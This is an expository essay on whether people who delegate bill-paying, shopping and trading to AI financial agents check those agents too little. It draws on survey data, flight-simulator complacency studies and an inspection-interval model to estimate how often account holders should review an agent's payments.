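# Automation Complacency and User Oversight of Financial Agents

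## What financial agents do and what is left to the account holder

A financial agent is software that carries out money tasks for a person and chooses at least some of the steps itself. Such agents pay bills, move savings, trade shares and buy goods, often without asking each time. The account holder does less of the work but still has to catch the mistakes. Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators use the term automation complacency when a person checks an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and so misses failures. Researchers don't yet know whether financial agents make account holders complacent, or which designs keep people informed and in control. Most of the evidence comes from other settings: simulated cockpits, automatic bill payments, and programmers who supervise coding agents.

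Suppose a household lets an agent pay its bills. The broadband contract fixes the price at $45 a month for two years. In the thirteenth month the provider wrongly ends a discount and bills $60, and the agent pays $60. The payment goes through on time, no warning appears, and the bank statement shows the same company name as every other month. If nobody intervenes, the household loses $180 by the end of the contract. The provider made the first mistake, but the agent also made one, because its task was to pay what the household owed. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces no warning and looks like normal work.

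To get the money back, somebody in the household first has to notice the $60 payment on the statement or in the agent's log. Then somebody has to judge whether the amount is right, which requires knowing the contract price, since the statement doesn't show it. Finally, somebody has to act by telling the agent to hold back the next payment, disputing the charge or asking for a refund. Oversight here covers all three steps, and each can fail while the others work. For example, a person may read every line but have forgotten the contract, or may know that $60 is wrong but find no way to stop the agent before next month.

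### How much the software decides

Autopay, known in the UK as direct debit, is a standing instruction to pay a bill without the customer having to act. The biller sets the amount and the date, so autopay makes no decisions and is not strictly an agent. It is still a useful comparison because it is old enough for economists to have measured its effect on people's attention.

Rule-based saving tools go slightly further by moving money when a condition is met, for instance by rounding each card purchase up to the next dollar or setting aside $100 on payday. The account holder chose the rule and can predict every transfer, though this is harder with versions that calculate the amount from recent income and spending. Robo-advisers are automated portfolio managers. They buy a mix of funds based on the customer's stated goals and tolerance for losses, then trade periodically to keep the mix on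 target. The customer chooses a level of risk but not the individual trades, so judging a trade requires knowing the target mix.

The newer products use what the industry calls agentic AI. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan for the nonprofit FinRegLab, describes it as systems that perform self-directed tasks in pursuit of high-level goals, potentially with little human involvement after someone has set the objective. It also notes that trading bots have acted on their own within fixed boundaries for years. The newer agents differ partly in being less predictable. A conventional fraud-screening model gives the same answer to the same inputs, while a generative model samples from a probability distribution and can answer the same request differently. This probably matters for oversight, because someone who has watched a savings rule work for a year knows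 what it will do next month, while a year of good results from an agent built on a language model is weaker evidence of what it will do next.

Quick and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes use the word "agent" for tools that only give advice. OpenAI's two money products differ greatly, since one gives advice and the other makes purchases.

In May 2026, OpenAI launched a finance feature in ChatGPT as a preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. The feature answers questions and has a dashboard that shows investments, spending, active subscriptions and upcoming bills. Quartz (2026) reported that it can connect to more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions and debts but, as The Next Web noted, not full account numbers. According to OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, the feature cannot move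 money, pay bills, make trades or change account settings. Anthropic has a comparable feature in Claude, and *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) reports that the two differ in their privacy settings.

A read-only assistant of this kind might alert the household to a broadband charge that went up by a third. It could also miss the increase or wrongly reassure the household about it. In either case, only a person or another tool can move the money.

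ChatGPT Wallet lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, make purchases. OpenAI released it on 13 November 2026, again to US Pro subscribers first. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the user first registers a card. Before each purchase, the user sees the basket, the price and the card to be charged, and the purchase goes ahead only if the user confirms it with a face scan, fingerprint or other security check. Visa, Mastercard or American Express then generates a token, a stand-in number for the payment, and the purchase is charged to the user's actual card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet to require a security check for every purchase while keeping card details from the agent.

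So for now the account holder has a chance to notice and judge a payment before any money leaves the account. Quick and colleagues reported at the time that OpenAI's general-purpose agent of 2025 also needed approval before a purchase, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. But OpenAI does not intend to keep requiring approval for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) says the company expects users to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods that they approve beforehand. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) described the same aim in June, when Visa and OpenAI announced that agents would eventually complete transactions without a manual checkout for each one.

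Robinhood, a US brokerage app, already offers its customers that choice for trading. In May 2026 it opened its platform to agents that customers bring themselves, which takes some technical skill. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened the separate accounts these agents trade from, according to Robinhood (2026). On 29 September the company announced Robinhood Agents, which sit inside the app and need no technical setup. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account for it, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions in plain English. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives the simple example "Buy $200 of Ford stock."

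The 150,000 customers who had opened agentic accounts were about half a percent of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers, and they were technically minded early adopters. Roberts reported that all 29 million would have access starting that week, but the company's own announcement said only that agents would come "soon" to eligible US customers. Robinhood also says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts calls these transactions, but they presumably include actions such as looking up a price, so we can't tell from this figure how many trades agents make.

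By default the customer approves each trade, but can switch approval off at any time. Robinhood also announced Loops, a feature it had yet to launch, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly. The agent might check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or run all night "to look for opportunities while you sleep". Approving each trade is impractical overnight because the customer is asleep. Customers who want overnight trading will therefore have a reason to turn approval off, and they will then review trades only afterward, if at all. The customer still bears any losses when approval is off, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026).

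Robinhood has company. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that let customers connect their own agents.

### What people say they would hand over, and what they do

The best available figures on public willingness to use AI to manage money come from *AI Consumer Research*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The FCA commissioned an online survey of 5,026 UK adults with an everyday bank account, conducted in April 2026. Each respondent read about three versions of one of five imagined services. In the first, an AI reviews the person's accounts and makes recommendations. In the second, it can also act, but asks permission each time. In the third, it acts alone within rules or goals the person has set. The table shows the share who would "definitely" or "probably" use each version.

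| Group or service | AI only recommends | AI acts with permission | AI acts alone within set rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All respondents | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| People who have used AI | 48% | 40% | 28% |
| Service: managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Service: moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

Willingness to use the AI falls as its autonomy rises in every case, and for respondents as a whole the larger drop comes when the AI stops asking for approval. The household with the broadband bill is closest to the bottom right cell. That cell shows that 16% would use a money-moving service that follows their instructions about paying bills, acts without case-by-case approval and notifies them afterwards. All respondents saw the three versions in order of rising autonomy, which invites comparison and may have exaggerated the fall somewhat.

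Respondents to the FCA survey also predicted how each version would affect them, a topic close to complacency. For each effect, the researchers subtracted the share who expected harm from the share who expected a benefit. The balance for making people more knowledgeable about their own finances was +21 points for the AI that recommends, +12 for the one that asks permission, and −8 for the one that acts alone. The balance for reducing the chance of a mistake was +20, +6, and −13, in the same order. People still expected the autonomous version to save them time, by a margin of 14 points. They seem to expect to give up some knowledge for convenience. These are forecasts about imagined products, and nobody has checked them against what happens to users.

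In the same survey, 16% of respondents actually used AI for at least one personal finance task, mostly to summarise or explain information (72% of these users) or to suggest what to do (61%). Only 14% of these users, or about 2% of all respondents, gave an AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. Yet 13% of all respondents said they would be willing to give an AI real-time access to their banking data, and 20% said they would use one that acts alone. The 20% is a poor forecast of use, because an AI that moves money by itself needs live access to the account, and at least a third of the people who said they would use one were unwilling or unsure when asked about that access.

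The low figure for use may also reflect limited availability, since the polling took place before any of the 2026 launches described above, and both Robinhood Agents and ChatGPT Wallet serve only US customers.

People's reports of their own checking are more encouraging. Among those who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other sources, and 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion. But people tend to overstate their diligence, and these answers concern advice. Someone who has to fill in an application has a natural moment to compare, which an account holder doesn't have when an agent pays the broadband bill.

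Willingness to delegate also varies with trust in AI. The FCA researchers identified 1,114 people who use AI at least monthly and trust it to admit when it does not know something or to avoid misleading information. Of this group, 51% were likely to use the autonomous version, against 21% of regular users without that trust. Fewer of them worried about losing control over their money (42% against 57%). Some may have good reason for their trust, from long experience with tools that worked. But the people most willing to let an agent act alone appear to be the least inclined to doubt it, so the general public's caution is poor evidence of how closely actual users will monitor an agent.

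American data on behaviour is more limited. PYMNTS reports that 37% of the heaviest AI users rely on AI as their main tool for managing money, which could mean anything from asking a chatbot for a budget to letting an agent pay bills. Robinhood's count of 150,000 accounts reflects actual behaviour, but it does not measure how many of those customers turned approval off or how often they check on the agent.

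### The kinds of error

An agent can go wrong in several ways, and they differ in what the account holder must know to recognise them.

- Wrong amount. The agent pays $60 where the contract says $45. The figure is on the statement, and the account holder needs to know the right one.
- Wrong payee. The rent goes to the previous landlord. The sum and the date look right, so a person who skims amounts will pass over it.
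- Duplicate. A payment seems to fail, the agent tries again, and both go through. Each line is correct by itself, and only the pair is wrong.
- Omitted payment. The agent never pays the insurance premium. No line appears anywhere, and the account holder has to remember that one should.
- Misread instruction. A customer asks for $200 of Ford stock and the agent buys 200 shares. Judging this takes a record, or a good memory, of the request.
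- Unsuitable but permitted choice. The agent renews an insurance policy at a fair price, within its limits, although the household has sold the car. It has broken no rule, and only someone who knows the household's circumstances can object.

Merchants, as well as agents, can cause omitted payments. Pogorelec notes that merchants' fraud filters may flag legitimate purchases by ChatGPT Wallet, which are then declined or cancelled. Some companies also restrict agents deliberately. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Meta's shopping assistant and that United Airlines has restricted agents' access to its platforms. If the agent does not report the refusal clearly, the account holder learns of it when the parcel or ticket does not arrive.

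Different tools make different errors. Autopay can pay a wrong amount but cannot misread an instruction, because it has none to interpret. A savings rule makes an unsuitable choice only when its owner has let the rule go out of date. Agents that trade or shop can get an amount wrong, duplicate a payment, misread an instruction or make an unsuitable choice. The account holder or a second piece of software can catch a wrong amount or a duplicate by comparing the payment with a bill. Catching a misread instruction or an unsuitable choice requires knowing what the person wanted, which may not be written down anywhere. The result of a trade is a poor guide to whether the agent made a mistake, because a sensible trade can lose money and a trade that went against the customer's instructions can make money. A customer who profits from such a trade has little reason to look into it.

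## When checking less is complacency and when it is reasonable

A customer who never looks into a profitable trade may be careless, or may have sensibly decided that reading the trade log isn't worth the time. Only the careless customer is complacent. To tell the two apart, we need to know roughly how much checking would have been enough, which is the difficult part of defining complacency.

Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that the definitions generally agree on three conditions. A person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than someone in their position should, and this causes harm because they miss a failure, act on a false signal or react too late.

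Suppose the household with the broadband overcharge doesn't open a statement for a year and loses $180. We can't judge from the loss alone whether a year was too long to wait, even though somebody was supposed to be monitoring the agent. If the agent makes one mistake every thirty years, checking once a year may be plenty.

### Bias, fading attention and lost skill

People can also miss an agent's errors for reasons other than complacency, and the remedies differ.

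Automation bias means following an automated recommendation against other available evidence. Suppose someone in the household sees the $60, remembers that the price should be $45, asks the agent about it, and accepts its answer that $60 is correct. This person checked and noticed the problem but trusted the agent over their own memory, so checking more often wouldn't have helped. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) notes that researchers had typically studied complacency and automation bias separately, and tries to explain both through attention. It concludes that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Most account holders are in that position, since they have to fit reviewing bank statements around work and family.

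The vigilance decrement is the decline in attention as a person spends longer on a task. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, distinguish it from complacency, which they attribute to uncritical reliance that leads people to overestimate a system's competence. A person's attention can fade even if they completely distrust the system. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, writes that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue on theoretical grounds that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans. So no reasonable standard can require an account holder to watch an agent continuously.

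A ten-minute review of a bank statement is well within the half hour that Bainbridge gives as the limit for sustained attention. Declining vigilance probably matters more for someone who watches a trading agent all afternoon or reads two years of statements in one evening. In practice, over-reliance and failing vigilance can be hard to separate. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of aviation incident reports in which 77% of suspected over-reliance cases also involved a probable failure of vigilance.

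Skill loss is gradual. Bainbridge wrote about process plant operators, whom designers had left to monitor the automatic controls and take over when they failed. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them. People also recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and they develop a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

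Bainbridge's point about knowledge seems to carry over to household bills, though managing them takes much less skill than running a chemical plant. Someone who has paid the bills by hand for ten years knows roughly what broadband costs, but may have forgotten five years after handing them to an agent. Someone who has used an agent since their first job may never have known. Either could review the account on schedule every time and still see nothing odd about paying $60 for broadband. This extrapolates from control rooms, and Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements.

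Bainbridge also saw a limit on monitoring that practice can't remove. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Customers of a robo-adviser are in much the same position. They can see that it sold one bond fund and bought another, and perhaps that the overall mix still looks right, but few could say whether the trade was good.

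### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machinery, argued that researchers can't call anyone complacent until they know how much checking would have been right. A person watching several instruments can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure is therefore not proof of complacency. Merritt and colleagues similarly call it somewhat circular to infer complacency from an error, since the definition of complacency already includes the error as a consequence.

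Moray also disliked the blame that the word implies. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki's remark from 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may lie in the system's design. The article illustrates how readily investigators use the word with a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it looked at, going back to 2005. The article says this may have been a convenient label.

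Parasuraman and Manzey concede a good deal in their reply. According to Merritt and colleagues, the two include the normative rate in their definition of complacency, so a missed failure is no longer enough by itself to show it. They also treat complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones, which makes it less of a character flaw, and they accept that this shift may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. I think this answers the complaint about blame fairly well. It doesn't answer the complaint about the missing standard, because someone still has to work out what the normative rate is.

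Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and compared it with data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliable automation had made them complacent. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the model of household accounts below it depends on reliability, so a norm for one setting may be wrong for another.

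Other researchers have measured complacency without any such norm. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems in imagined situations, and counted less monitoring as more complacency. Someone with good reason to check a system rarely, because it rarely fails, still scores as complacent. An older questionnaire, which theirs was meant to replace, asked whether a cash machine feels safer than a human teller for depositing money, though people who agree may simply be judging cash machines well.

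### How often a household should check

Engineers have a standard way to schedule checks on equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. A hospital's standby generator, for example, can be broken for weeks without the staff knowing until they test it or the power goes out. An error in a bank account can go unnoticed in the same way. Nakagawa's *Inspection Policies* (2005) sets out a model, easily adapted to a household, in which every check has a cost and every undetected failure costs more the longer it lasts.

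Let c be the cost of one review of the account, mostly the value of the person's time. Errors occur at random, on average λ per month. Each error costs the household ℓ dollars a month until someone stops it, and the money already lost is not recovered. The household reviews the account every T months, and we assume for now that each review finds every error.

Reviewing every T months means 1/T reviews per month, at a cost of c/T. An error is equally likely to begin at any time between two reviews, so on average it runs for T/2 months and loses ℓT/2. With λ errors per month, the losses average λℓT/2. The total monthly cost is therefore

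c/T + λℓT/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of reviewing and increases the losses. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λℓ/2, equals zero. Solving for T gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/(λℓ))

At this interval the household spends exactly as much on reviewing as it loses to errors. Nakagawa points out that the formula has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock, with the cost of placing an order in place of the cost of a check.

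As an invented example, suppose a review costs $5 of somebody's time and each error loses $20 a month. If the agent makes an error every ten months on average (λ = 0.1), the best interval between reviews is √5, or about 2.2 months. If it makes one every hundred months (λ = 0.01), the best interval is √50, or about 7.1 months. The table shows the monthly cost of reviewing more or less often than these intervals.

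| Checking interval | Monthly cost, one error per 10 months | Monthly cost, one error per 100 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | $6.00 | $5.10 |
| Best interval | $4.47 (2.2 months) | $1.41 (7.1 months) |
| 6 months | $6.83 | $1.43 |
| 12 months | $12.42 | $1.62 |
| 36 months | $36.14 | $3.74 |

(The square root is an approximation. In Nakagawa's model, where an item that has failed can't fail again until somebody replaces it, the exact condition is e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/ℓ. This gives 2.2 and 7.0 months, so the difference hardly matters here.)

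A more reliable agent justifies less checking, but the best interval between checks grows only with the square root of reliability, so a tenth as many errors lengthens it by a factor of about three. Higher stakes shorten the interval by the same rule. If each error by a trading agent lost $2,000 a month instead of $20, with an error every ten months, the best interval would shrink from 2.2 months to about a week.

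The total cost also changes little near the best interval. Doubling or halving that interval raises the total by only 25%. It would be unfair to call someone complacent for reviewing an account every four months when the formula gives 2.2, though the label could be fair if they waited two or three years.

With the more reliable agent, checking every month wastes more than checking once a year. People do sometimes check too often. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes a laboratory task in which people had to keep a control matched to a randomly varying signal, and each look at the signal carried a penalty. They tended to avoid long gaps between looks even when long gaps were part of the best strategy. Whether account holders do the same with their statements is unknown.

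The example also shows what Moray was worried about. A household that follows the best schedule for the more reliable agent takes 3.5 months on average to find an error and loses an average of about $71 on it, compared with $22 for the less reliable agent. The worst-case loss with the more reliable agent is $141. Someone who saw only that loss would probably say the household had become complacent about a good agent, although it had followed the formula exactly.

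### What a refund deadline changes

So far the household has never got any money back. Suppose instead that it can recover any wrong payment it reports within D months. (Actual deadlines depend on the country and the type of payment.)

The first case is an error that repeats, like the broadband overcharge. When the household finds the error, it recovers the last D months of overpayments and loses only the older ones. With that change, the same reasoning as before gives a best checking interval of √(D² + 2c/(λℓ)). With a two-month deadline, the interval rises from 2.2 to 3.0 months for the less reliable agent and from 7.1 to about 7.3 for the more reliable one. The household can therefore check a little less often and still lose less. For the less reliable agent, the monthly cost falls from $4.47 to $2.00.

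A one-off error, such as a duplicate payment, differs because the whole amount, L, leaves at once, and finding it early has no advantage over finding it just before the deadline. If the household reviews the account every T months and T is longer than D, it finds a share (T − D)/T of these errors too late. The monthly cost is then c/T + λL(1 − D/T), which either rises or falls steadily as T increases, depending on the values. The household should therefore review once per deadline period or not at all. Reviewing is worthwhile if λLD, the amount the household can expect to recover in one period, exceeds c.

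Suppose the deadline for claims is two months and a household's agent makes a $100 duplicate payment once every ten months on average. A review every two months would then recover an average of $20, which justifies its $5 cost. The household should ideally review a few days before the deadline to leave time for the claim. If the agent makes this error only once every hundred months, each review recovers an average of only $2. Checking for duplicates then costs $2.50 a month, while never checking loses an average of $1 a month. Never checking can therefore be reasonable, at least for small one-off errors by a reliable agent.

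These are averages, so a household that would miss its rent after losing $100 has good reason to check more often. Losses can also grow. Bainbridge warned that automatic controls may camouflage a failure by correcting for it until the trend is out of control. A savings agent that keeps topping up a current account could hide overspending in the same way until the savings run out. The formula assumes a steady loss, so the checking interval it gives would be too long in this case.

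### Unknown error rates and imperfect reviews

The model assumes that the household knows λ, which is unlikely. But the best checking interval depends on the square root of λ, which limits the damage from a bad guess. Someone who believes the agent errs every hundred months, when it really errs every ten, will check every 7.1 months instead of every 2.2. This raises the monthly cost from $4.47 to $7.78. The extra cost grows with the square root of the loss per error, so if each error lost a hundred times as much, the extra cost would be only ten times as large.

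A household needs a long time to learn an agent's error rate from its own account. If the agent makes an error every ten months on average, a household that checks every payment perfectly still has a 30% chance of finding no errors in a year. It would need 30 months without an error to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and 25 years without one to rule out a rate of one error per hundred months. By then the company would have replaced the agent several times, and each new version could have a different error rate.

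People tend to decide that checking less is safe before they have enough evidence. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively once these have worked acceptably for a long period. Much less evidence can also reassure people. Aerossurance describes a near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, when track workers who had walked back along a line open to trains without harm assumed they could do it again after lunch. Account holders who don't check have a further problem, because they see no silent errors whether the agent is excellent or terrible.

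*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) gives a minimax schedule for unknown failure rates, which keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible. Because more errors always mean a higher cost, the household should use the review interval for the highest error rate it finds believable. This will often be too cautious and waste some time on reviews.

The assumption that every review finds the error is even less realistic. If each review instead catches a given error with probability p, the error runs for T(1/p − 1/2) months on average. When p is one half, the best review interval for the less reliable agent drops from 2.2 months to 1.3, and the monthly cost rises from $4.47 to $7.75. People who miss errors should therefore review more often, provided that each review has an independent chance of catching them. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*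 (Parmigiani, 1996) solves this problem exactly and for more general patterns of failure.

Someone who misses an error in a bank account will often miss it again at the next review. A person who accepted a $60 charge in March because they had forgotten the contract will probably accept it in April as well. It may be better to review the account more thoroughly and less often. Suppose that getting out the contracts doubles the cost of a review to $10 but means the person finds every error. The best interval is then 3.2 months, and the monthly cost is $6.32, which is lower than with a quick look every 1.3 months.

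The formula doesn't account for skill loss, because it treats the chance of catching an error as fixed. A person who hasn't seen the bills for seven months may have forgotten what they should be. Reviews probably become slower and less accurate as the interval grows, which is a reason to check somewhat more often than the formula recommends or to keep a list of the expected amounts. How much more often is unclear, because it depends on how quickly people forget the amounts.

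### Some hard cases

Whether a $15 charge is worth a separate review depends on whether it will repeat. If it is a single purchase, a review that costs $5 of the user's time is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above one in three, so skipping it is reasonable. If it is an overcharge that will repeat every month for a year, $180 is at stake, and the same review is worthwhile at a chance of about 3%. The user may not know which of these it is without looking. But nobody needs a separate review for each payment. Someone already reading the statement can check one more line for a few cents' worth of time, so skipping the $15 line is hard to defend.

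The person's reasons matter too. Aerossurance quotes the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, who recommends dropping the word "complacency" and asking how people perceive a risk and how much of it they tolerate. One person ignores the $15 because they believe the agent can't make mistakes, while another knows it can but would rather lose $15 now and then than read statements. Learning about the agent's errors might change what the first person does, but the second has already taken them into account. I would call only the first person complacent, and only if their belief is wrong by enough to matter.

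Visiting a banking app often is a poor measure of how well someone checks it. A person can open the app every week, far more often than the schedules above recommend for household bills, and scroll to the bottom without taking anything in. Merritt and colleagues mention two failed attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. They conclude that the problem lies in where people direct their attention, not simply in where they look. Bainbridge similarly observed that operators who have to keep a log to stay alert can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

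Looking at an agent's payments should count as a check only if the person compares them with something, such as a contract, a budget or a memory of last month's bill. Someone who looks every week without comparing the payments with anything is not checking them. This is complacency if the person could easily have paid attention and the stakes justified it.

The hardest case is a person who can't know the agent's error rate, perhaps because the agent came out last month. Moray's objection fully applies here, since even a researcher couldn't say what the right checking interval is. But a range of plausible rates may be enough for a judgement. If every plausible rate lies between one error per ten months and one per hundred, the best interval is between 2.2 and 7.1 months, so checking every four months is reasonable. A person who hasn't checked for three years is checking too little at any rate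 in that range, because their cost is more than twice the lowest possible at one error per hundred months and eight times the lowest possible at one per ten.

When even the range is unknown, it is probably sensible to start with short intervals between reviews and lengthen them as clean reviews accumulate. The company behind the agent can learn the error rate much faster. With 10,000 accounts and one error per hundred months in each, it would have about 100 errors to study every month. It would have to audit accounts to find them, because customers report only the errors they notice. If a company knows the error rate and doesn't share it, Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blaming the operator seems fair.

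## How detection changes as errors become rarer

People who rarely find errors may check less carefully. The chance that a review catches an error may therefore fall as the agent improves, although the checking formula treats that chance as constant. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly by having people fly a simulated aircraft while software monitors some of the instruments, so applying their results to households is an inference.

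### The flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation in two experiments. In one experiment, each person did three jobs at once: using a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, pumping fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and watching four gauges that software monitored for them.

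*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report for the US Navy, had already described what appears to be the same three-job experiment. Its 24 participants worked through twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. Sixteen times in each block, the needle on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected the fault, lit a red warning and put the needle back in four seconds. When the software failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key. The researchers told participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also told them to concentrate on the other two jobs.

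For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups started with roughly equal detection rates. From the second block onward, people with constant software caught significantly fewer of its failures, and the gap grew. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80%, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The averages usually quoted for the experiment are 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the software off, which left all 16 faults to the participants. The constant group improved but still didn't catch up.

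Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose software missed seven faults per block caught about the same share of those faults as people whose software missed two. With 24 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. The researchers had expected constancy to matter because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form an opinion of a device that behaves the same way each time they meet it, and then stop revising that opinion.

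In the other 1993 experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor. They caught failures very efficiently, and the software's reliability had no effect. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them when they had other things to do.

### Automation that almost never fails

Even the more reliable software in the 1992 report failed twice every ten minutes, far too often for an agent that pays bills. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies with more realistic reliability. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. As reliability rose, they trusted the software more and monitored it less well, and their monitoring kept getting worse with experience. The level of reliability mattered here, perhaps because Bailey and Scerbo tested a higher range.

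Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would notice a single failure across three sessions, the closest laboratory equivalent to an agent that makes one mistake in several years. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey report in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* that Molloy and Parasuraman, in an earlier single-failure experiment in 1996, also found that people monitored a highly reliable system poorly.

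*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, adds that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were worse monitors overall. If this also holds for monitoring financial agents, it is worrying, because in the FCA's survey the people who trusted AI most were also the most eager to let it act alone.

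Bailey found that people also did worse on more demanding displays, and that this gap grew with experience. Similarly, participants in a separate experiment in the 1992 report noticed half of the oddities in software that steered for them, but only a quarter of those in software that managed the fuel, a more complex job. A long run of good results may therefore weaken people's checking of a robo-adviser's trades more than their checking of a broadband bill.

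Onnasch and colleagues provide the most useful numbers, because they tested four levels of reliability. They gave 65 engineering students the same three flying tasks for 30 minutes. One group watched the gauges unaided. The others had an alarm that signalled most faults, and they had to find the rest themselves. The last column below is the number of faults the alarm missed multiplied by the share of those that the students also missed.

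| Reliability of the alarm | Faults missed by the alarm, out of 16 | Share of these that students caught | Faults that got past both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 4 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% | 0.5 |

The students caught a smaller share of the failures as the alarm improved, which fits the findings on highly reliable software, but this trend was not statistically significant. With the best alarm, they caught 20 of only 39 failures, so that share could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. But fewer faults got past both the alarm and the student as the alarm improved.

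Overestimating the alarms' reliability doesn't explain the missed faults. Students with the two most reliable alarms underestimated them, guessing 80% for the alarm that was right 87.5% of the time and 87% for the one that was right 93.75% of the time. They still looked at the gauges less than the other groups did.

### Two reasons people miss rare errors

One reason is that people turn their attention to other tasks. Onnasch and colleagues tracked the students' eyes and found that those with the best alarms spent more of their time looking at the steering task. The extra attention didn't help much, though, since by the last ten minutes all the groups steered about equally well. Similarly, in the 1992 report, people with constant software were no better at steering or managing fuel than the others, even though they missed more on the gauges. People seem to withdraw attention from reliable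 automation without always putting it to good use.

The other reason is that even people who are looking give up too soon after many searches that turn up nothing. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found this when they asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that loosely resembled luggage scans. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%.

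The two reasons suggest different failures when an account holder has a list of transactions to review. If their attention is elsewhere, they don't open the list, or they scroll through it while cooking dinner. Setting aside ten minutes just for the account might solve this, since people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly everything. But those people were still finding failures every few minutes. An account holder who sits down with 60 transactions after finding nothing wrong in the last 600 may run into the rare-target problem, which removing distractions doesn't solve. They may read every line at first, then every third line, and close the app before they reach a duplicate payment at the bottom.

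The 30% figure probably doesn't carry over to account holders. People searching the images knew what a tool looked like, while an account holder often doesn't know what form an error will take, which makes the search harder. On the other hand, an account holder can go through a list of payments from first to last and check each one against a budget. Someone who does that no longer has to decide when to stop searching, so the effect may shrink.

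### The share missed and the number missed

A more reliable agent usually isn't more dangerous, even if users catch a smaller share of its errors, because there are fewer errors to miss.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 transactions and makes 50 errors. If the account holder catches 80% of them, 10 get through. A better agent makes only 5 errors in the same number of transactions. Even if the account holder now catches only 40% of them, just 3 get through.

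In fact the better agent can't do worse than 5, even if nobody ever looks. More errors could get through than before only if the account holder had previously let through fewer than 5 out of 50, which means catching more than 90%. The same reasoning works for any improvement. Let N be the original number of errors, d the share the account holder caught, and k the factor by which errors fall. Before the improvement, N(1 − d) errors got through. Afterwards at most N/k can. The second number is larger than the first only if

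d > 1 − 1/k

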